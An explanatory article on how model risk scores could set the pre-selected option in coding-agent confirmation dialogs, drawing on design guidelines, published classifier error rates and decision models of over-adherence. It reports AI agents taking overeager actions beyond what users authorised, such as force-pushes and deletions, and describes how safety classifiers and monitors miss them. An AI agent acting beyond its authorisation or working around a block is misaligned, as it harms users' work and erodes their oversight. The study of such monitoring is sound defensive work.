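# Pre-selected default options in confirmation dialogs driven by model risk scores

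## Confirmation dialogs, defaults and risk scores

A confirmation dialog is a prompt that stops an action until a person approves or denies it. Software has long used these dialogs for file deletion and installation. Coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on someone's machine, now use them too. Many dialogs have a default option, which is the answer that takes effect, or takes the least effort to give, if the person changes nothing. When a model estimates the danger of each action, that estimate can determine which option is the default.

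Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a code repository. The agent proposes a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared copy of the project's history and may be hard to undo. A second model reads the command and rates it high risk. A dialog then shows the command, a red label and two buttons, with "Deny" pre-selected. If the developer presses Return, the command doesn't run. If the agent had proposed listing the files in a folder instead, the second model would have rated the command low risk and the dialog would have pre-selected "Approve".

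The rating is a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely an action or case is to turn out badly, sometimes combined with how bad that would be. The highlighted "Deny" is a risk-driven default, which means the score determines the default in each case. The threshold is the score at which the default switches from approve to deny. A developer who clicks "Approve" anyway overrides the default.

### The forms a default can take

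Keyboard focus is the most literal form of pre-selected default, because pressing Return triggers one particular button. On the Mac, this is the rightmost button in an alert, according to *buttons*, a page of Apple's developer documentation. Visual emphasis, such as bold text or a filled colour, is separate in principle, but toolkits tend to combine the two. Apple gives developers of iPhone apps a single "preferred action" setting that highlights a button's text and also ties the Return key to it when a physical keyboard is connected. An experiment that compares a highlighted button with a plain one may therefore be changing the effort needed to choose it as well as its appearance.

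A pre-ticked box in a confirmation dialog adds a second decision to the one the user is already making. The code editor Cursor showed such a box, labelled "Enable Auto-review", on the card where users approve a command. In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user objected that approving one command with the box ticked changed the approval settings for everything. Cursor conceded that this was not clear enough on consent, and added that the editor saves the user's choice if they untick the box.

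A form can also open with a value already filled in, so the person corrects an existing answer instead of entering a new one. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, the starting value was the algorithm's risk estimate.

Other defaults take effect when nobody acts. A hospital system can send a standard order unless a doctor removes it. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from the design system of Amazon Web Services, instead treats silence as refusal and tells designers to cancel a request that nobody answers and to report that nothing ran. A legal presumption similarly sets the outcome for a whole class of cases, and an official who wants a different outcome has to rebut the presumption with reasons.

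The easiest answer to a confirmation dialog can differ from what the same product does when nobody answers. In the confirmation dialogs of Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic binds Enter to "yes" and Escape to "no", which makes approval the default when a user is present. But Anthropic explains that when the program runs with no permission mode set and nobody at the keyboard, it denies calls that need approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve them.

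### Four elements that designs bundle

The red label and the highlighted "Deny" in the force-push example are separate interventions, though they appear together. A design can show a score, recommend an action, pre-select that action, or make the other choices take more effort, and it can do any of these without the others.

Microsoft's release notes *Visual Studio Code 1.120* (2026) describe an experimental badge that shows the risk of each terminal command with little more than a generated sentence explaining the command. The badge is green ("Safe") if the command only reads files or prints output, orange ("Caution") if it modifies the workspace, installs packages or sends data over the network, and red ("Review carefully") if its effects may be difficult or impossible to undo. The red label draws attention to the command but does not favour either answer.

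A recommendation requires both a risk score and a rule that turns the score into advice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls this rule a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and points out that identical predictions are consistent with many different recommendations. The same five percent chance of losing data might justify "deny" on a hospital's live database and "approve" on a student's scratch folder. Whoever sets the rule decides how much risk is acceptable, and that decision is easy to mistake for part of the prediction.

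A dialog can pre-select an option without giving users a usable score or reason. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the Windows 7 period, criticises an Internet Explorer security dialog that used its wording and a highlighted "No" to advise against opening a page. The dialog did not explain the danger well enough for anyone to judge it. Microsoft concluded that users would probably continue anyway and feel bad about it.

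The remaining element is the effort an answer takes. For some irreversible deletions, Cloudscape keeps the "Allow" button disabled until the user types a confirmation phrase. This slows approval without advising against it. A form that requires a written reason for only one answer works the same way, though the user also has to defend that choice.

The separation matters because the elements probably act on people in different ways, for which researchers have separate names:

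- Anchoring is the pull of a value seen first on the judgement made afterwards. A developer who reads "87 percent risk" before reading the command may settle on a higher estimate than the command alone would have suggested.
- Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or rely on its silence, in place of checking for oneself. It covers the developer who denies a harmless command because the label is red, and also the one who approves a harmful command because no label appeared.
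- Recommendation dependence is an extra cost a person feels when an error follows from going against a recommendation. A developer may doubt the highlighted "Deny" and still choose it, because a mistake made against advice is harder to live down.
- Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt as it is repeated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers blocked about 17 percent of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

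Plain effort belongs beside these. Pressing Return is easier than moving to another button, whatever the person thinks of the model.

### From information to binding rules

Albright arranges decision settings on a four-step spectrum, from least to most reliant on algorithms. Each step has a counterpart in the coding-agent prompt.

| Step on the spectrum | Counterpart in an agent's prompt |
| --- | --- |
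| No algorithmic information | The command and two plain buttons |
| Algorithmic predictions | A risk label beside the command |
| Predictions and recommendations | A risk label and the advice to deny |
| Algorithm-based rules dictate the outcome | The software blocks the command and no dialog opens |

A risk-driven default belongs on the third step because a person still makes the decision, but it sits near the fourth. How near depends on how hard it is to override. If one extra click reverses the default, the design is close to ordinary advice. If reversal requires a supervisor's signature, few people will attempt it, and the threshold will determine most outcomes. When nobody responds and the default takes effect automatically, the case is in practice on the fourth step.

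A dialog can highlight "Deny" because of a score that the user never sees, a common-sense design that fits the spectrum badly. The user gets the model's conclusion without the information behind it, whereas Albright's third step adds recommendations to visible predictions. Even a visible score may be coarse. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that judges in the Kentucky bail system Albright studied saw "low", "moderate" or "high", but not the points behind the label.

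The spectrum also helps in interpreting evidence. Albright observes that much earlier research compares the first step with the fourth, to test whether algorithms alone would outperform people, or with one of the middle two. Comparisons between the second and third are rarer. The third step covers both a line of advice and an answer already selected, so applying a finding about advice to pre-selection requires further argument.

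### Fixed defaults and what the platforms advise

Most defaults in software are fixed by a designer, who chooses them once for each type of dialog. In Microsoft's table of such choices, routine confirmations default to proceeding, risky actions to not proceeding or to the safe choice, and security confirmations to not proceeding. If an action has unintended consequences, the default depends on how significant they are. If the user's intention is ambiguous, the default is the most likely response. The general rule in Microsoft's *UX checklist for desktop applications* is to pre-select the safest and most secure value, and to use the most likely or convenient one only when safety and security are not factors.

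Setting a fixed default for each action type already sorts actions by risk, but a person does the sorting in advance and it applies to every instance of the type. A risk-driven default sorts each action when the prompt appears. This is more precise, since two force-pushes can differ greatly in what they destroy, but it introduces a new kind of error. A false positive is a harmless action scored as dangerous, so the dialog pre-selects "Deny" for work the developer wants done. A false negative is a dangerous action scored as harmless, so the dialog pre-selects "Approve" when the developer needed the warning. How often a "dangerous" label is right depends partly on the base rate, the share of all actions that are in fact dangerous.

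When a risk score sets the default, the highlighted option also gives the user information about the particular command, which it wouldn't if "Approve" were always the default. A highlighted "Approve" is then evidence that a model rated the command safe, so the user has some reason to rely on it, though whether that is wise depends on the model.

Platforms disagree on the default button for destructive actions. An earlier version of Apple's *Alerts* suggested making "Cancel" the default, so that people would have to choose another button deliberately to destroy anything. Apple revised its advice on default and Cancel buttons in February 2024, and the newer text of *Alerts* says not to make Cancel the default. If designers want people to read an alert instead of reflexively pressing Return, it advises having no default button, which amounts to active choice because the person must pick an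 answer. An older guideline from GNOME, the Linux desktop project, falls between Apple's two positions. It says never to make a destructive or irreversible button the default, and to set no default if no button is suitable.

Microsoft's guide would support highlighting "Deny" for the force-push, while Apple's current advice counts against it. Both are designers' judgements rather than experimental results, and both were written for a different situation. Microsoft defines a confirmation as the direct result of an action that the user initiated, but the developer in the example asked for a tidy repository and the agent chose to force-push. Apple comes closest to covering this case when it separates destructive actions that people chose deliberately from those they did not. Someone who picks "Empty Trash" should be able to confirm with Return, because the button does what they meant to do.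 People appreciate a warning style on a button whose destructive effect they didn't intend. Many of an agent's commands seem to belong with the unintended actions.

Cloudscape's guidance on agents is not to pre-select or focus the approve action for risky operations, because a stray Enter or click could confirm something consequential. For a one-time decision, it puts the initial focus on the heading so that neither button is favored.

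### What agent products pre-select

The documented defaults in current products tend to favour approval. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* says that when a user of the Copilot agent in Visual Studio Code keeps manual permissions, "Allow Once" is the default action for terminal commands, web fetches and file access requests. Broader grants, such as permission for the rest of the session, are in a dropdown. "Allow Once" is the narrowest form of approval, but Microsoft's old Windows guide would have a security confirmation default to no. The release notes for the experimental risk badge don't mention any effect on the buttons. If both features apply to one prompt, a developer can see a red "Review carefully" badge above a default of "Allow Once".

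Anthropic shows that Claude Code's prompt for a shell command can offer four answers: "Yes", two broader forms of yes, and "No" at the bottom. Anthropic notes that the y and n keys also answered confirmations by default until version 2.1.280, and that users now have to bind them themselves. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* describes similar choices for Copilot's command-line version (once, for the session, or for the current location from then on) and does not mention a pre-selected one. OpenAI's Codex lets users approve an action once or that type of action for the session.

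In its old guide, Microsoft says that a confirmation is unnecessary and should be removed if one response is likely about 98 percent of the time, with possible exceptions for security, legal and safety matters. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, which is close to that threshold. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are inattentive, but it does help explain why vendors now use model judgements to remove prompts.

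Several products already use a model to review an agent's actions. Microsoft says that under "Assisted permissions" in Visual Studio Code, a language model assesses every tool call, and only the calls it does not approve reach the user. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, sends calls to a classifier that blocks those it judges dangerous. It falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that approves or denies actions in the user's place. The user can overrule a denial for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again. Cursor's *Terminal integration* lists a comparable mode as the editor's default. Cursor says this mode prompts the user when the agent still tries to proceed after the classifier has blocked an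 action.

In this documentation, a model's assessment determines the colour of a badge or whether a dialog opens. None of these vendors describes a highlight that moves between "Approve" and "Deny" with the score, as in the force-push example. But the choice of default matters more when a model filters calls, because most of the calls that still reach a person are ones the model declined to pass. In such a dialog, the easiest response is to overrule the model if the default is "Allow" and to agree with it if the default is "Deny".

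## How models score the risk of an action

A model that rates an agent's command may be estimating any of four things:

- the chance that the command does harm
- how bad the harm would be, and whether anyone could undo it
- whether the user authorised the command
- the answer this user would probably give if asked

These estimates can differ widely for the same action, such as the force-push from the opening example. The chance of losing work is small if nobody else has pushed to the branch lately, but the severity is high because any lost commits may be hard to recover. The authorisation is weak because the developer asked for a tidy repository and never mentioned rewriting history. A developer who approves almost every prompt would probably approve this one too. The default would therefore be "Approve" if it were based on the chance of harm or the predicted answer, and "Deny" if it were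 based on severity or authorisation.

Some designs multiply the chance of harm by its severity to get the expected harm. By this measure, a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 hours of work is equal to a certain loss of 10 hours. Most people would probably want different dialogs for those two cases.

Other systems score these quantities separately. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps. The safeguard includes a small scoring component, trained on harmful and harmless actions, that outputs a single number for the risk of carrying out a proposed action in the phone's current state. Anthropic had a model re-grade flagged Claude Code sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured severity, with 0 for a reversible change in the local workspace, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how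 explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Codex applies a similar pair of judgements before an action runs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed when policy allows them, and critical-risk actions are denied. A high-risk action can proceed only if the user has given enough authorisation and no matching rule denies it. A high-risk action can therefore be approved for one user and denied for another, depending on what each asked for.

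### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the classifier behind auto mode. Most actions don't reach it. Claude Code automatically allows file reads and searches, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. The classifier evaluates shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the machine.

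The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose because a persuasive explanation could sway the verdict, and it strips out tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. It missed the fewest when Anthropic removed the user's messages, but it then blocked things users had plainly requested. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex also reads the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, and it can run its own read-only checks.

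Each action then goes through up to two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it does not flag the action, the action runs.
2. If the filter flags the action, the same material goes back to the model with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. The model compares the action with a list of block rules (force-pushing over history is one), then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorised.

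Under the prompt's standard, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions. The "overeager" set contains real cases in which an agent, trying to help, went beyond what the user had approved.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
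| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95 percent of the false positives, but it also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. This is because it runs only on actions the first-stage filter has flagged, so it can clear a flag but can't catch dangerous actions that the filter passed.

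The 17 percent figure is quite uncertain because it is based on 52 cases, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions where an employee denied the action or a later review flagged it, so they leave out harm that nobody noticed. The 0.4 percent figure is based on far more data, though all of it came from Anthropic staff.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, it took the request "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push. In others, it took an earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

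By August 2026 Anthropic had given the classifier more context. It now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination. After changes of this kind, its miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12 to 7 percent. The added context helps the classifier judge damage, but does little to clarify what the user meant by "clean up".

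Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that more powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests at detecting risk and discerning what the user intended. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1 percent of real requests to leave the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex normally runs commands.

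Ranking the two products on these numbers would be a mistake because Anthropic's overeager cases are real, while OpenAI's are synthetic. OpenAI also measured its approval rate on requests that users had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so their approval is weak evidence that a request was harmless.

### When the verdict sets a default

These error rates describe models acting alone. Nobody in the tests saw a score, a recommendation or a pre-selected button, and the same errors would have different consequences in a dialog.

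When auto mode denies an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed. Anthropic says a false positive therefore leads to a single retry. If the verdict instead set the default in a confirmation dialog, a false positive would interrupt the person and highlight "Deny" for an action they wanted. After a false negative, auto mode immediately runs an action it should have blocked. A dialog would give the person a chance to stop that action, but "Approve" would be highlighted.

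That holds only if every action opens a dialog. When a model filters the calls first, as under Microsoft's "Assisted permissions", the risky calls it misses never open a dialog, so no choice of default can help with them.

The developer is best placed to correct a mistake about consent, because they know what "clean up the PR" was supposed to cover. But a default based on the classifier's final verdict could hide the problem. If the classifier detects the danger of the force-push but wrongly treats it as authorized, it returns "allow". The dialog would then pre-select "Approve", and the developer might never learn that the danger was detected. Assessing danger and consent separately would avoid this, because the dialog could show the possible damage and let the developer decide whether they had agreed to it.

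If the fast filter alone set the default, the dialog would pre-select "Deny" for about 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions, compared with about 4 if both stages set it.

### Scoring what a command does

The text of a command may not show what the command will do. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The word "clean" refers to instructions in a project file called a Makefile. Depending on the project, those instructions might delete a folder of build files that the next command will regenerate, or they might delete the source code and the repository's history. A model that reads only the command has to give it the same score in both cases.

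*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce Caper, a system that runs a command before judging it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with no network access. It runs the command there, records the system calls and withholds the output from the agent. From that record it builds a short report of the command's output, lasting file changes, attempted connections and reads of protected files. A language model compares the report with the user's task and returns "allow" or "block", with a confidence and a reason. Caper keeps the changes if the answer is "allow"; otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

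In one recorded case, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to contact outside addresses. The model blocked it with a confidence of 0.98.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. One of them, SABER, has 682 tasks in which carrying out a legitimate request naively causes a specific harm. With Caper, 6.7 percent of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 percent for six existing systems and 19.7 percent with no approval step. However, the agent completed fewer tasks safely with Caper (48.6 percent) than with no approval step (57.4 percent), mostly because it declined or paused more often.

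The other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, is the team's own extension of an earlier one. It has 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin that uses the same request and the same command but calls harmless code. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3 to 94.1 percent with the existing systems. With Claude Code's auto mode, the figure was 62.7 percent. Caper blocked 1.0 percent of the safe twins. A large gap is expected because this benchmark is built around harm that doesn't appear in the text, so SABER is probably the better guide to ordinary work.

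Without Caper's effects report, the same model blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins. When it predicted the effects from the command and the files involved, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but it still blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. With the observed effects, it blocked 1.0 percent of them. A model that has to guess an action's effects can be cautious enough to prevent most harm, but in a dialog, that caution would mean highlighting "Deny" for many harmless actions.

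Caper keeps the network off because it can only undo changes inside its container. The force-push would do its damage on a remote server, so the report could show an attempted connection but not the overwritten history. The report also covers only one run, and some programs behave differently the next time.

### Scoring the tool, or predicting the user

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan uses a language model to label each tool when an agent discovers it, before the agent has proposed any action. The model works from the tool's name, description and input format. Its labels cover the type of action (such as deleting, sending or spending), the sensitivity of the data, and whether the action affects other people, money or the physical world. Because the model doesn't look at individual calls, a tool that deletes files gets the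 same label whether the agent is deleting a scratch file or a tax return. A default based on these labels would therefore be close to the fixed defaults that platforms already set for each type of action.

Three people labelled 120 tools for comparison with the model. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model matched the full set of human action labels for 69.0 percent of them and the main action for 90.0 percent. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a typical collection might be easier to label.

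Yan then simulated a rule forbidding each type of action. The classifier missed 14 percent of the tools the rule should have stopped and stopped 4 percent of the tools it should have allowed. When answers with a confidence below 0.6 were sent to the user, unreviewed misses fell to 11 percent and unnecessary interventions rose to 7 percent. The cut-off did little because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below it. Yan also ran ten difficult tools through the classifier ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs. These errors did not affect Yan's accompanying user study, which used labels fixed in advance.

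A permission predictor estimates how the user would answer a permission request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an AI assistant could share particular items of personal data with particular tools. Their predictor combines a language model, which is given the user's past answers and some background information, with a method that finds other users who answered similarly. It was right 85.1 percent of the time. It would have shared the data in 15.2 percent of the cases where the user said never to share it, and withheld the data in 14.8 percent of the cases where the user said always to share it.

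Participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a program that always shared would have been right 69 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent for the predictor. With no record of a user's earlier answers, the predictor reached 66.9 percent, slightly worse than always sharing. A history of one to four queries added 10.8 percentage points. The team also counted only firm answers ("always" or "never"), which probably removed the hardest cases.

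Predicting approval is also a different goal from preventing harm. Claude Code's users approve almost every prompt, so a model that always predicted "approve" would nearly always be right but would never flag a dangerous command.

### Calibration

Caper's 0.98 and Yan's 0.6 cut-off both depend on how far a model's stated confidence can be trusted. A risk score is calibrated if its numbers match what happens: among all the actions scored at 80 percent, about 80 percent turn out to be harmful. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators sort the actions into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share that turned out harmful:

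$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,h_b - s_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of actions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $h_b$ is the harmful share and $s_b$ is the average score. Suppose a model scores 900 actions at 5 percent, and 45 of them are harmful, as predicted. It scores another 100 at 90 percent, but only 60 are harmful. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03, which looks excellent even though all the error comes from the high scores that would highlight "Deny".

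An accurate classifier can still give unreliable confidence estimates. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models, which screen text for unsafe content, and reports that two of the strongest classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence estimates. Qwen3Guard also made substantially more errors with over 90 percent confidence than the best-calibrated model did. Guard models classify text rather than commands, so this is only indirect evidence about agents. Still, it is a reason not to show a classifier's confidence in a dialog just because the classifier is usually right.

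Developers can often repair calibration after training. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's plan from nine features, such as its length, cost and irreversible steps. It then applies Platt scaling, which passes the raw score through an S-shaped curve fitted to a separate set of cases with known outcomes. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of about 6.5, to 0.013. When a plan breaks exactly one critical safety rule, the system blocks it if the score is 0.75 or more and asks the user if the score is lower. With the score, the system chose the intended response (allow, block, ask or revise) in 64.1 percent of test cases, compared with 36.7 percent with rules alone.

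All of those plans were synthetic, and only 60 were available for fitting the curve. Dangerous plans are almost certainly rarer in real use than in a benchmark built around them, so a score calibrated on the benchmark would be too high in practice.

A threshold can be set without calibrated probabilities. *CORA* requires only that riskier actions get higher scores. The designer states how much harm is tolerable, and the method calculates the threshold from a set of cases with known outcomes. That is enough for choosing which option to pre-select, but a dialog that displays "87 percent risk" needs calibrated scores because the percentage states a frequency.

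Many products show a label such as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a number. If "medium" runs from 30 to 70 percent, commands at 31 and 69 percent get the same label, while commands at 69 and 71 percent get different ones. *ProbGuard* (2026), which concerns unsafe text from language models, argues that discrete labels make it harder for a guardrail to express calibrated risk. It estimates a probability instead, and builds its training targets by sampling many possible continuations of a response.

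A risk score can also hide uncertainty. YoloFS-Ext has equal numbers of dangerous tasks and safe counterparts, so a model that scored every task at 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. A "medium" label on `make clean` could mean that the command has moderately bad effects, or that the model had no information about its effects. The developer could resolve the second case by opening the Makefile, but couldn't tell from the label that this was needed.

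## Turning a score into a default: thresholds, base rates and over-adherence

A risk score alone doesn't settle where the default should switch from "Approve" to "Deny". That also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $c_I$ be the cost of blocking a harmless action, $c_{II}$ the cost of allowing a harmful one, and $p$ the chance that the action is harmful. Approving has an expected cost of $p\,c_{II}$, because it goes wrong only if the action is harmful. Denying has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_I$. Denying is the cheaper answer once

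$$p > p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses from the two kinds of error. Suppose a developer loses one minute when a safe command is blocked and three minutes when a harmful one runs. The threshold is then 1/4, or 25 percent. If the harmful command would destroy a working day of 480 minutes, the threshold falls to 1/481, about 0.2 percent. If the model gives the force-push a 1 percent chance of doing that much damage, the risk is above the threshold and the dialog should highlight "Deny", even though the command is probably harmless.

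This formula requires a calibrated probability. For a classifier that outputs only "block" or "allow", as Anthropic's does, the number to compare with $p^*$ is the share of blocked actions that are dangerous, which depends on the base rate.

### How often a "Deny" default is right

Suppose agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous (an invented base rate). Every action opens a dialog, and a classifier sets the default. The classifier has the error rates Anthropic published for its two-stage system, 17 percent false negatives and 0.4 percent false positives.

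| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Deny" pre-selected | 83 | 400 | 483 |
| "Approve" pre-selected | 17 | 99,500 | 99,517 |

A highlighted "Deny" is right in 83 of 483 cases, or about 17 percent. It is still very informative, since only 0.1 percent of all commands are dangerous. But a developer who checks a few of these prompts will mostly find harmless commands.

In general, with base rate $\pi$, false-negative rate $\beta$ and false-positive rate $\alpha$, the share of "Deny" defaults that are right is

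$$\frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

The two error rates come from different test sets, so nobody has observed them together in one stream of work. The 17 percent figure comes from a small sample, but the share of correct "Deny" defaults stays between 15 and 19 percent across that figure's confidence interval of 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the dangerous commands it had planted in its study of paid testers. The classifier blocked 89 percent of them, and using that rate gives a share of 18 percent.

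The base rate matters far more. If one action in 100 were dangerous, about 68 percent of the "Deny" defaults would be right, compared with 2 percent if one in 10,000 were.

If users accept every default, they stop 83 dangerous actions, let 17 run and block 400 harmless ones. If they approved everything, all 100 dangerous actions would run. Accepting the defaults is therefore better if a dangerous action costs more than about 4.8 times (400/83) as much as blocking a harmless one. This is the cost threshold again, because $p^*$ drops below 17 percent at that ratio.

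The fast filter alone would catch about 93 of the 100 dangerous actions but would pre-select "Deny" for roughly 8,500 harmless ones. For each additional dangerous action it caught, it would refuse about 780 more harmless ones. For people who accept every default, the fast filter is the better choice only if allowing a dangerous action is more than about 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

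A careful user could do better than either by reading only the 483 prompts that default to "Deny". If they judged each one correctly, they would approve the 400 harmless actions and deny the 83 dangerous ones. They would still miss the other 17 dangerous actions, which are spread among the "Approve" prompts at a rate of about one in 5,900.

### When going against the advice costs extra

Most people fall somewhere between reviewing perfectly and pressing Return every time. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model such a person in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. This person has information the machine lacks and thinks about the decision, but also treats the machine's recommendation as a default.

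The person chooses between a safe action ("Deny" in a confirmation dialog) and a risky one ("Approve"). The person and the machine each have one piece of private evidence about the case. A designer chooses the rule that turns the machine's evidence into a recommendation. The person sees the recommendation, knows the rule behind it, and decides.

The designer cares only about $c_I$ and $c_{II}$. The person cares about those costs too, but feels an extra loss after a mistake that went against the recommendation:

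| Mistake | Made on the machine's advice | Made against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denying a harmless action | $c_I$ | $c_I + \Delta_I$ |
| Approving a harmful action | $c_{II}$ | $c_{II} + \Delta_{II}$ |

Under recommendation dependence, overriding a recommendation carries an extra loss only if the override turns out to be a mistake. One source of this is fear of blame, as when a judge releases a defendant against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive it from loss aversion. If a person measures each outcome against what the recommended action would have produced, and weighs losses $\lambda$ times as heavily as gains, then the extra losses for the two types of error are $\Delta_I = (\lambda - 1)c_I$ and $\Delta_{II} = (\lambda - 1)c_{II}$, where $c_I$ and $c_{II}$ are the ordinary losses. The more serious error therefore also carries the larger extra loss.

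The extra losses change how sure the person has to be. Without them, the person approves whenever the chance of harm is at most $p^*$. With them, the cut-off depends on the advice:

$$p^{\text{approve}} = \frac{c_I + \Delta_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_I} \qquad\qquad p^{\text{deny}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}$$

If $c_I = 1$, $c_{II} = 3$ and $\Delta_{II} = 4$, a "Deny" recommendation lowers the cut-off from 25 percent to 12.5 percent. A developer who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent would approve the command if the advice carried no extra loss, but now denies it. That 20 percent already includes whatever the developer learned from the recommendation, so the shift in the cut-off is purely a distortion from the designer's point of view.

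Four of the paper's propositions bear on defaults. Proposition 1 states that, for a fixed rule, larger extra losses never reduce adherence. As these losses grow without limit, people override only when they are certain. Proposition 2 states that the designer's expected loss never falls as $\Delta_I$ or $\Delta_{II}$ rises, because the person's own knowledge has less influence on the decision. It also shows that in some settings every recommendation rule is worse than no advice at all. This can't happen to a person who understands the advice and has no recommendation dependence, since they could ignore it.

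In Propositions 6 and 7, the threshold at which the machine should recommend "Deny" generally differs from $p^*$ and depends on the extra losses. Suppose those losses are small and some regularity assumptions hold, including that the two sets of evidence are independent given the shared context. Then a higher $\Delta_{II}$ means the machine should recommend "Deny" less often, and a higher $\Delta_I$ means it should recommend "Approve" less often. So the designer should cut back on whichever recommendation people follow too readily.

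So far the model covers only a recommendation. Pre-selection also adds effort to every override, whether or not the override is correct. McLaughlin and Spiess cover this case in an extension that adds a fixed penalty $d$ for departing from the advice. When the machine recommends "Deny", the cut-off becomes $(c_I - d)/(c_I + c_{II})$, and the main results still hold. But people may now follow advice they know is wrong. A developer who is certain a command is harmless will still leave "Deny" selected if overriding it is more trouble than the command is worth.

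### A worked example

In the paper's main example, the person's evidence $H$ and the machine's evidence $M$ are independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The action is harmful if the two add up to 1 or more. Each number on its own is also a calibrated risk score, so someone who sees only $H = 0.3$ should put the chance of harm at 30 percent. Half of all actions are harmful, which is unrealistic for an agent's ordinary work but keeps the arithmetic short.

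Set $c_I = 1$ and $c_{II} = 3$, so that $p^*$ is 0.25. A person without advice approves when $H$ is at most 0.25, and the expected loss is

$$\int_0^{0.25} 3h\,dh + \int_{0.25}^{1} (1-h)\,dh = 0.094 + 0.281 = 0.375$$

Now the machine recommends "Deny" when $M$ is above 1/2 and "Approve" otherwise. A person with no recommendation dependence combines this with their own evidence. They approve up to $H = 0.625$ after an "Approve" recommendation, but only up to $H = 0.125$ after a "Deny" recommendation. Each half of the cases contributes about 0.094 to the loss, so the total is 0.1875, half of what it would be without the advice.

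With $\Delta_{II} = 4$, the person who sees "Deny" approves only up to $H = 0.0625$. The expected loss rises to about 0.195.

That increase is small, about 4 percent of the reduction in loss from the advice. The extra loss changes the person's answer only when $H$ lies between 0.0625 and 0.125, where the two answers usually have similar expected losses. Even an unlimited $\Delta_{II}$, which makes the person deny everything the machine advises against, raises the loss only to 0.219. The loss-aversion version, in which $\Delta_{II} = 4$ comes with $\Delta_I = 4/3$, gives a loss of 0.213.

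Under these formulas, over-adherence to "Approve" is worse, since each additional mistake lets through a harm with a loss of 3. If $\Delta_{II}$ is zero and $\Delta_I$ rises above about 18, the expected loss passes 0.375 and the person would be better off without advice. A person who always accepts both recommendations has an expected loss of 0.5. A tired user who approves every dialog that highlights "Approve" behaves as if $\Delta_I$ were that high, though an extra loss 18 times that of the mistake itself may seem far-fetched as a feeling about blame.

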